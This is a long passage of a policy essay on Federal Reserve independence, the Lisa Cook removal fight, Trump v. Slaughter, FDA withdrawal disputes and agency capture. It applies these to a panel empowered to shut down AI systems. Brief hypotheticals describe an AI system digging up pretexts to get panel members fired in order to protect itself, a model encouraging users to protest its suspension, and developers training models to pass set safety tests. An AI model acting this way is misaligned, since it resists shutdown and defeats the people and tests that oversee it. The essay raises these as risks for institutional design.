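The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms. If every governor served a full term, one seat would open every two years, and a president would need eight years to choose a majority. But many leave early, which gives presidents more appointments. Lisa Cook, for example, joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, then received a full term that runs until 2038. The chair's term lasts only four years, so a chair who wants another still has a reason to please the president.

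The governors also share the decision. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has twelve voting members when every seat is full: the seven governors and five presidents of the Fed's regional banks. Commercial banks own the regional banks, and the White House does not choose their presidents. This makes the committee harder for the White House to control, but it risks capture by the banks, because some of the people exercising a public power come from institutions the banks own.

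Long terms would give governors little protection if the president could end them at will. Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves for 14 years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", but the law doesn't define cause. Until 2025, the governors' security depended as much on presidents' restraint as on the law, because no president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's first 111 years and the courts had never had to decide how much protection these words gave.

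A legislature that can't dismiss officials can still cut their funding. The Fed avoids this by setting its own budget and funding it mainly with interest on the securities it holds. Congress would have to pass a law to change this, while an ordinary agency can lose money in any year's budget negotiations.

Congress also limited the Fed's mandate to maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the committee has defined stable prices as 2% inflation. Other countries have gone further. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law made price stability the bank's main aim and allowed the government to dismiss a governor who performed badly against an agreed target. A clear goal helps officials explain an unpopular decision and helps the public see when they have failed. For example, by September 2026, US inflation had been above the 2% target for more than five years.

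A narrow mandate also gives officials a reason to stay out of other disputes. In 2026 Trump threatened to halt trade with countries that sell more to the United States than they buy from it, unless the Fed lowered rates. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to comment on trade policy and called independence "a two-way street" (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*).

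Finally, the Fed publishes its reasons. After each rate decision, the committee issues a statement and names anyone who voted against, and the chair takes questions from journalists. Outsiders can then compare the explanation with the economic data, which makes a politically motivated decision harder to hide. Warsh has reduced some of this openness. His September press conference lasted only 30 minutes, and he avoids hinting at future decisions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), one of the committee's eight meetings in 2027 will be devoted to long-term strategy, with no vote on rates and probably no policy statement, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028.

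Most of these rules protect officials from reprisal, but they do much less to limit the pressure that reaches them before a vote. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Warsh, the Fed chair, and advised him to vote with the rest of the committee because his vote would make no difference. *It's a raise against Trump* (Pringle, 2026) notes that they would not have talked around the time of the meeting, because the Fed observes a blackout period. But the blackout does little to limit a president's influence, since he can call the chair in other weeks and give his opinion on television in any week.

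### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993). It compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988, using an index of independence based mostly on the law. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to come with slower growth or higher unemployment.

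The pattern comes from only 16 countries, so something else could easily explain it. Adam Posen (1993) argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* that a country gets both an independent bank and low inflation when powerful groups, above all its financial industry, oppose inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found that legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and government debt.

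Later researchers looked at what happened when countries changed their laws. Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, expected reform to do little where political leaders already faced strong limits, because policy was already reasonable, or where they faced almost none, because they could ignore the new law. They found that inflation fell most in countries between these extremes. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) were more optimistic in *More Effective than We Thought*, which links greater legal independence to lower inflation across a large group of developing countries. The law therefore probably has some effect of its own, but how much depends heavily on whether leaders obey it.

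Researchers therefore also try to measure actual independence. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti counted how often central bank governors around the world lost or left their jobs. In developing countries, legal independence was only weakly related to inflation, but frequent turnover was associated with high inflation. Argentina had replaced its central bank governor nearly once a year for decades.

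Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a governor who always does what the president wants may keep the job for years. High inflation can also cause turnover as well as result from it, since a government may dismiss a governor who has failed. Some individual cases are clearer, such as Turkey, where the president dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after a large rate increase. Interest rates began to fall that autumn, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022, although high energy prices contributed.

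Leaders can also apply pressure without firing anyone. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) uses regular reports by country analysts to identify political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards. At any one time, around a tenth of the banks were reportedly under pressure, including some with strong legal protection. Governments nearly always wanted looser monetary policy, and pressure tended to go with higher inflation. The count probably misses pressure applied in private, and it may include public complaints that changed nothing.

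In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used presidential archives to record more than 800 personal interactions between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Presidents often talk to the Fed for good reasons, such as a financial crisis, so a rise in meetings does not prove pressure. To distinguish pressure from legitimate contact, Drechsel relied on the period before the 1972 election, when, according to historical records, Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would eventually raise prices by roughly 7% or 8%, with little or no gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one chair, and other economists attribute more of the inflation of the 1970s to oil prices and honest mistakes.

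Burns had the same legal protection as his predecessors, so Nixon could not easily dismiss him and did not try. Instead, Nixon's aides tried to influence Burns indirectly by planting a false story in the press that he was seeking a large pay rise while asking other people to accept limits on theirs.

### The attempts to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025, William Pulte, the director of the federal agency that oversees housing finance, posted a letter on social media accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she must resign. On 25 August, he told her she was fired. Cook denied the accusation and sued.

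A federal district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. It held that only an official's conduct in the job could count as cause, which would have excluded the mortgage claims. An appeals court left the order in place, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court did the same by five votes to four.

The government argued that courts could not review the president's decision, that almost any concern about a governor's integrity was enough to justify removal, and that a court could at most award back pay later. The majority replied that accepting any of these arguments would in effect turn for-cause protection into employment at will. It also held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before a final decision, which she had not received.

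The Court did not settle what counts as cause. It found the government's definition too loose and Cook's too strict, because hers covered only a short list of failings such as neglect of duty. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the answer depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The question is whether the charge shows that a person is unfit for the office or is a way to install someone "more congenial".

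His reason for setting a substantial threshold is the part of the ruling that matters most for other insulated bodies. If any alleged misstep, past or present, could serve as a "ready pretext" for removal, the threat would weigh on governors as they decided "what to say and how to vote", even if the president never fired anyone.

Long terms free officials from worrying about reappointment, but they also give them more to lose, so they work well only when removal is difficult. Suppose a governor values keeping her job *W* times as much as casting one vote the way she thinks right. She will give way if voting against the president raises her chance of removal by more than 1/*W*. If *W* is 2, that threshold is 50 percentage points. But a governor with twelve years left has dozens of votes still to cast and a reputation to protect. If that raises *W* to 20, the threshold falls to five points.

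The threat can also be used selectively. Few people could be sure that nobody would find a mistake in twenty years of their mortgage, tax and employment records. If the president's allies choose whose records to examine, they can leave friendly officials alone and investigate the others. This would put pressure on how officials vote even if every accusation were accurate.

The public also has a strong interest in honest central bankers, and a rule that made removal practically impossible would protect a governor who really had committed fraud. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the alleged fraud was sufficient cause for removal. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the majority had tried to resolve many new legal questions before any court had established the facts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*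 (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the ruling and *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Court struck down similar protection at another agency the same day. The majority was only one vote, so a change of one justice could reopen the question.

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a better procedure, and by 7 August his administration had restarted the process, according to AP's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reports that the White House told Cook that Trump was considering firing her. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the case. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) names its three members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump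 appointed to lead the federal agency on employment discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary.

Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026) and objected to Hassett's role in particular (Betz, *Lisa Cook's lawyer challenges impartiality of Trump panel reviewing Fed mortgage allegations*, 2026). Hassett defended the process as completely fair (Reuters, *White House hearing on Fed’s Cook delayed to December, Hassett says*, 2026). The White House first wanted a hearing in early November. It later moved the date to 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyer said she would not attend, although the committee had already warned that it might hold her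 absence against her. If the committee recommends removal and Trump agrees, the courts will probably have to decide whether the mortgage claims are true and serious enough to count as cause, which the Supreme Court left open.

The law has so far helped Cook stay in office. She was still there almost fifteen months after Trump first told her she was fired, long enough for ten scheduled rate decisions. But the required hearing may do little more than delay her removal, because the president can choose who conducts it. The Court required only a minimal process, perhaps entirely in writing. Judges can check afterwards whether the charges justify removal, and Cook's protection now depends mainly on how closely they examine those charges.

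### Interest rates under Kevin Warsh

Trump replaced Fed chair Jerome Powell with Warsh in May 2026. While seeking the job, Warsh had said the Fed could lower rates, and critics feared he would do whatever the White House wanted. Then the war with Iran raised energy prices, and inflation reached 3.7% in July.

Warsh talked about being tough on inflation, but in late July the committee left rates unchanged. He gave little explanation, and investors pushed up long-term interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh likely to side with financial markets over Trump*). By mid-September, the US government was paying 5% to borrow for ten years, for the first time in three years. Investors who expect more inflation want more interest to compensate, so a president who gets the Fed to hold down its short-term rate can end up with more expensive mortgages.

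On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%, its first increase since 2023. Trump called it "a raise against Trump" and described the committee as hostile and political, but stood by Warsh. Trump had chosen Warsh as chair in the hope of lower rates, yet Warsh voted to raise them less than two months before congressional elections. This is good evidence that the Fed was still acting independently, although conditions in the bond market also gave it a strong reason to raise rates.

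The October meeting is harder to interpret. The committee kept rates the same on 28 October, six days before the elections, although inflation was still far above target. Officials said they wanted more information, and they had already signalled that they preferred to move gradually. But they could have given the same explanation if they had wanted to avoid annoying the president before the elections.

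Cook voted to raise rates, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, joined her. It was Cook's first dissent since joining the Fed (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*) and the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented together (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The threat of removal did not make Cook vote for what Trump wanted. But she was already his target, and a vote for higher rates may even have helped her argue that the mortgage charges were an excuse. The Court's concern applies more to governors whom nobody has accused yet, and we can't tell from their votes what they would have done without her example.

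By early December, investors expected another rate increase at the Fed's last meeting of the year. *Fed rate hike all but certain* (Once, 2026) quotes a mortgage specialist who thought market prices already reflected the increase and said a call between Trump and Warsh had added political noise.

### What carries over to shutdown decisions

Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example resembles a shutdown decision more closely than inflation does. Suppose a government promises to suspend any AI system that fails a safety test. A hospital that believes the promise will keep a backup for its AI scheduling system, while one that doubts it will save the money and rely entirely on the AI. If enough hospitals go without backups, a suspension becomes so harmful that the government won't order one, and the doubters turn out to be right. A decision-maker insulated from political pressure could prevent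 this if people believed it would act, because they would then prepare and a suspension would do less harm.

But the comparison with inflation is imperfect, because keeping a useful AI system running brings real benefits, even when the system is risky. In the standard model, giving in to the temptation to inflate brings no lasting benefit, because people come to expect the extra inflation. Rogoff's warning about bankers who care only about inflation therefore applies even more to a shutdown panel. Members who cared only about danger would switch off systems that people badly need.

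The two kinds of decision also differ in ways that affect how well the Fed's protections would work.

| | Interest rates | Shutting down a widely used AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Up to eight decisions a year | Perhaps one every few years |
| Yardstick | Inflation, published monthly, against a 2% goal | No agreed measure of danger or of harm prevented |
| Correcting a mistake | Usually possible at the next meeting | Easy after a needless suspension, perhaps impossible after a missed danger |
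| Who notices | Borrowers and savers, who rarely connect a loss with one vote | Users, who know what they lost and when |
| Pressure in the other direction | Bond investors, often within days | No equivalent |

How often a body makes decisions matters because people need a record to judge whether an insulated body deserves its independence. In the earlier numerical example, an insulated decider was right 85% of the time and an accountable one 75%. It would take about 100 decisions to tell them apart reliably (with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). At eight meetings a year, a 14-year term at the Fed contains 112. A panel that ruled on one AI system every two years would take 200 years to make 100 decisions. Rate decisions are not independent of each other and rarely have a clear right answer, so the Fed's real record is less informative than the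 count of meetings suggests, but it is still far more informative than the panel's would be over the same period.

For the same reason, reputation is a weaker safeguard for a shutdown panel than for a central bank. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government keeps its promise of low inflation because it will face the same people again next year. A panel that expects to make only one important decision during its members' terms has little to gain later from being credible now, and nobody can predict its behaviour from earlier cases.

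Published reasons are less useful when the public has no measure to check them against. Anyone can compare Warsh's explanation with the inflation figures, but outsiders would need the test results, and often access to the system, to check a claim that an AI system is too dangerous. Publishing the criteria in advance would help, as it would have in the Fable 5 case, although a developer might then train its models to pass the specified tests.

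High interest rates have sometimes angered the people they hurt, too. When Paul Volcker's Fed raised rates sharply around 1980, home builders mailed him pieces of lumber and farmers drove tractors to the Fed's headquarters. But high rates hurt many groups gradually, through lenders and employers. When an AI system is shut down, its users all lose the same thing on the same day and know who shut it down. They may also have been talking to it every day.

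The most important difference from central banks may be the lack of pressure in favor of a shutdown. Bond investors punished the Fed within weeks for appearing soft on inflation, and Posen argued that independent central banks survive because the financial industry supports them. The people who would gain most from shutting down a dangerous AI system are its future victims, who don't yet know they would be harmed. Insurers, rival developers or groups already harmed might argue for a shutdown, but rivals have their own motives. A panel could have all the Fed's legal protections and still hear almost entirely from people who want the system kept on.

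Long staggered terms and a secure budget would transfer fairly easily to such a panel, because neither depends on a way to measure performance or a long record. For-cause protection could transfer too, but the panel would face the problem in Cook's case. Experts on AI often have shares, former employers, research grants and years of public statements, any of which could supply a pretext for removal. An AI system could search all of this quickly and cheaply for every member, either for a developer who asked it to or to protect itself. A rule like the district court's, which counted only conduct in office, would block most of these pretexts. But it would also protect a member who had hidden a serious conflict of interest before joining, unless it made an exception for false statements during appointment.

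## What protects regulatory agencies, and what US law now forbids

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. It let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve the same day, but the reasoning in the FTC case covers nearly every federal agency that gives orders to companies. If Congress created an agency that could shut down AI systems, the president could fire its leaders for any reason. Most other protections for agencies remain legal, such as having their own funding and limiting the jobs officials can take after they leave. But these protections are weaker when officials lack job security, and American drug regulation shows how differently an agency in that position can act when patients fight to keep a product.

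### Protections besides job security

Lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can remove its heads only for cause. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, Texas Law Review, 2010) argues that this definition misses much of what matters when a rich industry's wishes conflict with the needs of a scattered public. The industry can lobby Congress, offer officials jobs and withhold information, and none of this requires the president to fire anyone. *Designing Agency Independence* (Metzger, 2011) argues that the right design depends on what the agency should be independent from.

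Controlling its own funding protects an agency from politicians who would punish it through its budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, said members of Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget if it pursued aggressive rules. An agency funded by fees from the companies it regulates avoids this threat but may come to depend on those companies. Two US banking regulators were funded by fees from banks that could cheaply switch to another regulator. According to Barkow, the two competed for banks by using their powers to block state consumer-protection laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, but a drug company can't take its American application to another regulator. An AI agency would need the same monopoly. Its fees should also not depend on how many systems are running, or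 it would lose money whenever it shut one down.

Required qualifications make it harder for a president to appoint loyalists who know little about the subject. For example, two of the five members of the board that oversees company auditors must be certified accountants. But a president can usually find a qualified person who shares his views.

Many commissions limit one-party control by allowing no more than three of their five members to belong to the same party. Members from the other party can publish a dissent, which alerts Congress and the press to a questionable decision. The limit mainly delays a new president's control. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to get a majority for their party on such commissions. Party balance might also do little for AI, because opinions on its dangers don't divide neatly by party. A commission could have three Republicans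 and two Democrats who all opposed shutdowns.

Limits on later employment reduce the temptation to please a future employer. For example, Fed governors who leave before their terms end may not work for a member bank for two years. But such limits are usually short. If an official expects to spend ten years at an AI company, a two-year ban removes only a fifth of the reward for being lenient. A much longer ban would discourage experts from joining the agency, unless it paid them enough to make up for the lost opportunities.

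An agency also needs its own lawyers. If it must rely on the Justice Department to bring its cases, the president's appointees can block a case by refusing to file it. Most agencies can conduct their own civil cases in the lower courts. But in the Supreme Court the Solicitor General usually represents them, and has sometimes taken positions on securities law that the SEC did not share.

An agency with its own access to data doesn't have to depend on the industry's account of its products. Barkow recommends giving agencies research staff and the power to demand documents and inspect companies. She also recommends letting agencies testify to Congress without clearance from the White House budget office, so that the president can't suppress inconvenient findings. An AI agency would need access to the model and to records of its conversations, which would let it check whether the model had encouraged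 users to protest.

Barkow warns against making one agency both promote an industry and police it, because economic benefits are easier to measure than long-term harm and lobbyists defend them. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission for this reason and made a separate body responsible for nuclear safety. The Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of Fable 5, is a political department that also promotes American business.

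### What the Supreme Court decided

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and therefore did not exercise executive power. Congress then created dozens of similar agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts at first applied the precedent broadly, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in more recent cases.

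In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. The president needs officials to help him, but he can't be responsible for those he can't remove. An agency exercises executive power whenever it applies an act of Congress to private parties. The FTC does this by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court. Its commissioners therefore act for the president, and Congress can't stop him from firing them.

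Roberts also questioned whether independent agencies escape politics. In his view, protecting officials from the president often makes them more responsive to Congress, which controls their budgets and powers. He added that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. The same concern is a fair objection to an insulated shutdown panel.

The ruling leaves room for some exceptions. The Court said it was not casting doubt on the Federal Reserve's protection, to the extent that the Fed follows the tradition of the early national banks, which influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. It left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. It also noted that some offices only investigate and provide information, and might not exercise executive power. Justice Clarence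 Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, so it had five votes.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She argued that the Constitution does not settle the question, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had agreed for about 140 years that some agencies should have this protection. She also asked why the Fed should be treated differently, since if the founders knew that political interference could ruin monetary policy, the same concern might justify protecting other kinds of decisions. The majority relied on history and gave no practical reason why interest rates need more protection than, say, nuclear safety.

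Her most important point for agency design is that other protections are much weaker without job security. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. At the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

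Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given agencies enormous powers, perhaps because it believed their heads would be independent, and the president now controls those powers. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule or a prosecution from another. A power to shut down AI systems would add to that problem, because a president could use it against a developer he disliked or spare one he favoured.

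### The consequence for an AI agency

Suppose Congress created a commission of five AI experts and let it order any company to suspend a dangerous model. Each order would apply an act of Congress to a private company, and the Supreme Court defines that as executive power. The commissioners' expertise and the seriousness of the danger would not change this. Congress therefore could not bar the president from firing the commissioners without cause, and the president could fire all five the day before they voted.

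The Court has not ruled on such a commission, but under its reasoning Congress almost certainly could not protect the members from being fired by the president. Sotomayor's list of affected agencies includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is probably the closest existing model. That commission can order a power plant to stop operating, and in 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025. Giving the Fed authority over AI shutdowns would probably not protect those decisions either, since the Court linked the Fed's exception to the history of monetary policy.

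This gives people who want an AI system kept running a simpler target. They can persuade the president that shutting it down would lose him votes, rather than persuade five experts that it is safe, and he can then pressure the experts.

The ruling may make less difference to everyday decisions. Barkow writes that officials with for-cause protection usually resigned when a president asked them to, and that the average presidential appointee leaves after about two years anyway. Firing officials without the protection also hurts presidents politically. But the protection matters most when a president cares strongly about one decision and the official refuses to give way. Shutting down an AI system with 100 million users could easily be such a decision.

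### What remains possible

The ruling doesn't apply to life-tenured judges, states or other countries. Congress could also combine a politically controlled agency with protections other than limits on removal.

| Who acts | Protection from the president | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A federal judge | Life tenure | Someone has to bring a case |
| A specialised tribunal | Perhaps for-cause protection, which the Court left open | An order against a company may count as executive power |
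| A body that only investigates and publishes | Perhaps for-cause protection | It can't order a shutdown |
| A state agency or attorney general | The president can't fire state officials | Congress can override state law |
| A foreign regulator | The president can't fire its officials | Its order may reach only its own market |
| A federal agency with fee funding, expert members and limits on later jobs | None against dismissal | The president can replace its heads |

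Judges have the strongest protection, but they can't start a case themselves. The Supreme Court treats the decision to sue on the government's behalf as a core executive power, so the president can stop the federal government from asking a court for a shutdown. A developer, however, can always ask a judge to block a shutdown order. Relying on courts therefore makes it easier to stop a mistaken shutdown than to get a necessary one. Congress could reduce this imbalance by also letting states or injured people sue for a suspension, though weak lawsuits might then threaten useful systems.

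An investigating body would have less power but might act more freely. It could test AI models, publish its findings and say whether it recommends a shutdown. The president could ignore the recommendation, but he would have to do so publicly. Even this body's freedom is uncertain, because Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

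States have often acted when federal agencies did not. Barkow describes how New York's attorney general took on abuses in the investment industry before the SEC did, and how groups of states sued subprime lenders before the 2008 financial crisis. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have their own reasons to follow public opinion, but because there are fifty of them, a campaign would have to win over many separate officials. Federal regulators may also block states, as they did when they used their authority to stop states from pursuing lenders linked to national banks. A state might be able to stop a company from offering a model to its residents, but not from running the model elsewhere.

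Other countries can write their own rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine it for refusing. The size of the EU market gives the Commission some influence over what developers do elsewhere, though a developer might leave that market, and the US government could threaten trade measures in response. Regulators abroad also face pressure from their own governments. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chair of the competition authority and appointed a former head of Amazon's UK business as interim chair.

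### When patients fight to keep a drug

The FDA has never had the protection that the FTC lost. It is part of a cabinet department, and the president can fire its commissioner at will. It regularly makes decisions that resemble AI shutdowns, about products that users may believe keep them alive. Barkow considers it more independent than most executive agencies, because presidents need someone with scientific expertise to run it. Three of its decisions show how independent it is in practice.

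The first concerned Avastin, a cancer drug made by Genentech. In February 2008 the FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer under a fast-track procedure that allows approval on early evidence, on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit. In the original trial, the drug delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. Later trials found a delay of roughly one to three months and no sign that patients lived longer. The drug could also cause severe bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestines.

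In July 2010 the FDA's outside advisers voted 12 to 1 to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer. Genentech appealed, and at a two-day hearing in June 2011 women testified that the drug was keeping them alive. Critics accused the government of rationing care. The advisers again voted against the drug, this time unanimously, and in November 2011 the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval.

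The women may have been right about their own cases, since an average can hide a few patients who benefit a great deal. But nobody could identify those patients in advance, and women who had died while taking the drug could not testify. Campaigns for AI systems can have the same bias, because people a system has helped will write letters, while people it has harmed may have stopped using it or may never learn that it was involved.

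Hamburg's decision was also easier to accept because Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers. Doctors could therefore still legally prescribe it for breast cancer, although some insurers might not pay. A regulator could likewise bar an AI model from one risky use and allow its other uses. That would give fewer people a reason to protest, but some would find ways to keep using the model for the forbidden purpose.

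The dispute over eteplirsen was about whether to approve a new drug. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy gradually lose their muscles because they lack a protein called dystrophin. Sarepta, a small drug company, had tested eteplirsen for the disease in a trial of 12 boys. After the first 24 weeks all of them were taking it, so researchers had to compare them with boys from earlier studies. In a later trial, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. In April 2016 dozens of patients, parents and doctors spoke in favour of the drug at a public meeting. The FDA's advisers still voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not meet the standard for fast-track approval.

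The agency's reviewers agreed with them, but Janet Woodcock, the career official in charge of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. One of her senior scientists appealed, the commissioner deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016. Woodcock argued that even a small rise in dystrophin might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease with few treatments. According to the record of the internal appeal, she had also said that without approval Sarepta might not have the money to keep studying this drug and similar ones.

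In 2025 the same company suspended shipments of Elevidys, its gene therapy for the same disease. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for such products, had overruled reviewers to approve it in 2023. He overruled them again in 2024 to widen its use, although it had missed the main goal of its largest trial. By June 2025 two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped supplying it for such patients. In July the company disclosed a third death, in a trial of a related therapy. On 18 July the FDA asked it to stop all Elevidys shipments. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later.

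Families objected, because boys with Duchenne permanently lose strength while they wait. Conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks. On 28 July, ten days after its request, the FDA said shipments could resume for boys who could still walk. It explained that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil, which it had been investigating, was unrelated to the treatment. Prasad left the next day, which news reports attributed to the White House, but he returned within two weeks. In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and required its most serious warning, about liver failure.

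The final outcome fit the evidence reasonably well, since the two boys who had died after taking Elevidys could not walk. The timing is harder to explain because, as with Fable 5, the new evidence and the pressure arrived in the same few days. The finding about the boy in Brazil was a good reason to end the pause, but the attacks on Prasad gave the agency another reason.

Job security does not explain the differences between these cases. The president could have fired Hamburg at any time, yet she refused what breast cancer patients wanted. Woodcock had a more secure job and gave Duchenne patients what they asked for. The evidence probably mattered more. Hamburg had several large trials with consistent results, while Woodcock had a tiny study that left open the possibility that the drug worked. Breast cancer patients also had other treatments, and boys with Duchenne had very few. Three unusually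 controversial decisions can't show how often patients succeed, but they suggest that pressure works best when the evidence is weak and users have no alternative. A shutdown based on a few disputed safety tests could easily meet both conditions.

### Capture, and how hard it is to prove

Capture means that an agency drifts towards serving the interests it was set up to judge. People usually suspect the industry of capturing an agency, but an agency can also become too close to a product's users. The eteplirsen decision could fit either description, because the company and the patients both wanted the drug approved.

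Protecting an agency from politicians can make capture by industry worse. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that independent commissions were more open to private pressure than other government bodies, and several legal scholars have since agreed. An agency without a political patron may look for allies in the industry, which follows its work closely and can make that work easier or harder. A president has to win votes across the country, and so has at least some reason to overrule an agency that has grown too friendly with one industry.

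William Humphrey, the commissioner behind the 1935 case, is an awkward example for supporters of agency independence. For-cause protection was supposed to shield neutral experts from politics, but in his case it made a political appointee with industry ties harder to remove. Gorsuch's opinion describes him as a defeated politician who owed his FTC seat largely to party loyalty. He was also closely connected to north-western lumber companies that the FTC had recently investigated.

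Giving the president more control does not necessarily solve the problem, because companies can lobby the White House too. Barkow draws on work by Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who studied the White House office that reviews new regulations. They found that it tended to favour weaker regulation and was sympathetic to industry, and that its work was less visible to outsiders than an agency's. Government auditors found that the office's review led to significant changes in eight of the twelve rules they examined. Ending an agency's independence may therefore just shift lobbying from the agency to the White House.

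Critics often accuse agencies of capture on weak evidence. A lenient decision may come from bribery or the hope of a job, but also from honest disagreement, a small budget, a weak law or missing information. Barkow accepts that it is sometimes hard to tell industry influence from an agency's own judgment. Researchers who take the problem seriously ask for proof that the public interest required a different decision, that the agency moved towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts caused the move, and few accusations meet all three requirements.

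The bank regulators come close to a clear case of an agency serving the industry it regulates. They depended on fees from banks that could switch to another regulator, and they blocked state laws that banks disliked, though they may have sincerely preferred one national rule to fifty state rules. At the SEC, a lack of evidence can't fully explain the delay in acting on abuses in the investment industry, because New York's attorney general saw the same abuses and acted first. But he was also an ambitious politician with a lot to gain from a famous case. Moves between agencies and companies are weaker evidence of industry influence than they seem, since an official can impress a future employer by being tough and skilful as well as by being lenient.

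In the earlier numerical example, an insulated decider was better than an accountable one during a public campaign only if the chance of capture was below about 36%. Nobody can measure that chance for a new AI agency, and the agency would make too few decisions to estimate it well.

Barkow's design is also mainly a way to prevent capture. Nicholas Bagley's reply, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), points out that her design leaves open what to do about an agency that is already captured. Politicians would need good information to identify the problem and then the will to fix it, and Bagley expects that Congress could take a very long time to redesign an agency. One way to get better information about an AI agency would be to give its evidence to a second group of experts with no ties to the developer, who would reach their own conclusion before learning the agency's. A single disagreement would prove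 little, but if the agency's conclusions were repeatedly more lenient, its critics would have some evidence of capture.

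## Procedures that leave pressure less time or less to act on

Some procedures protect a decision without making the decider harder to dismiss. A legislature can put many closures into a single vote, a regulator can act before anyone outside knows, a court can restrict who talks to its members, and a developer can judge an AI system before it has users. The United States has closed hundreds of military bases and failed banks in these ways, over the objections of people who had a lot to lose. But none of these procedures undoes earlier persuasion, and a popular AI system may have been talking to millions of people for months.

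### Closing military bases in one list

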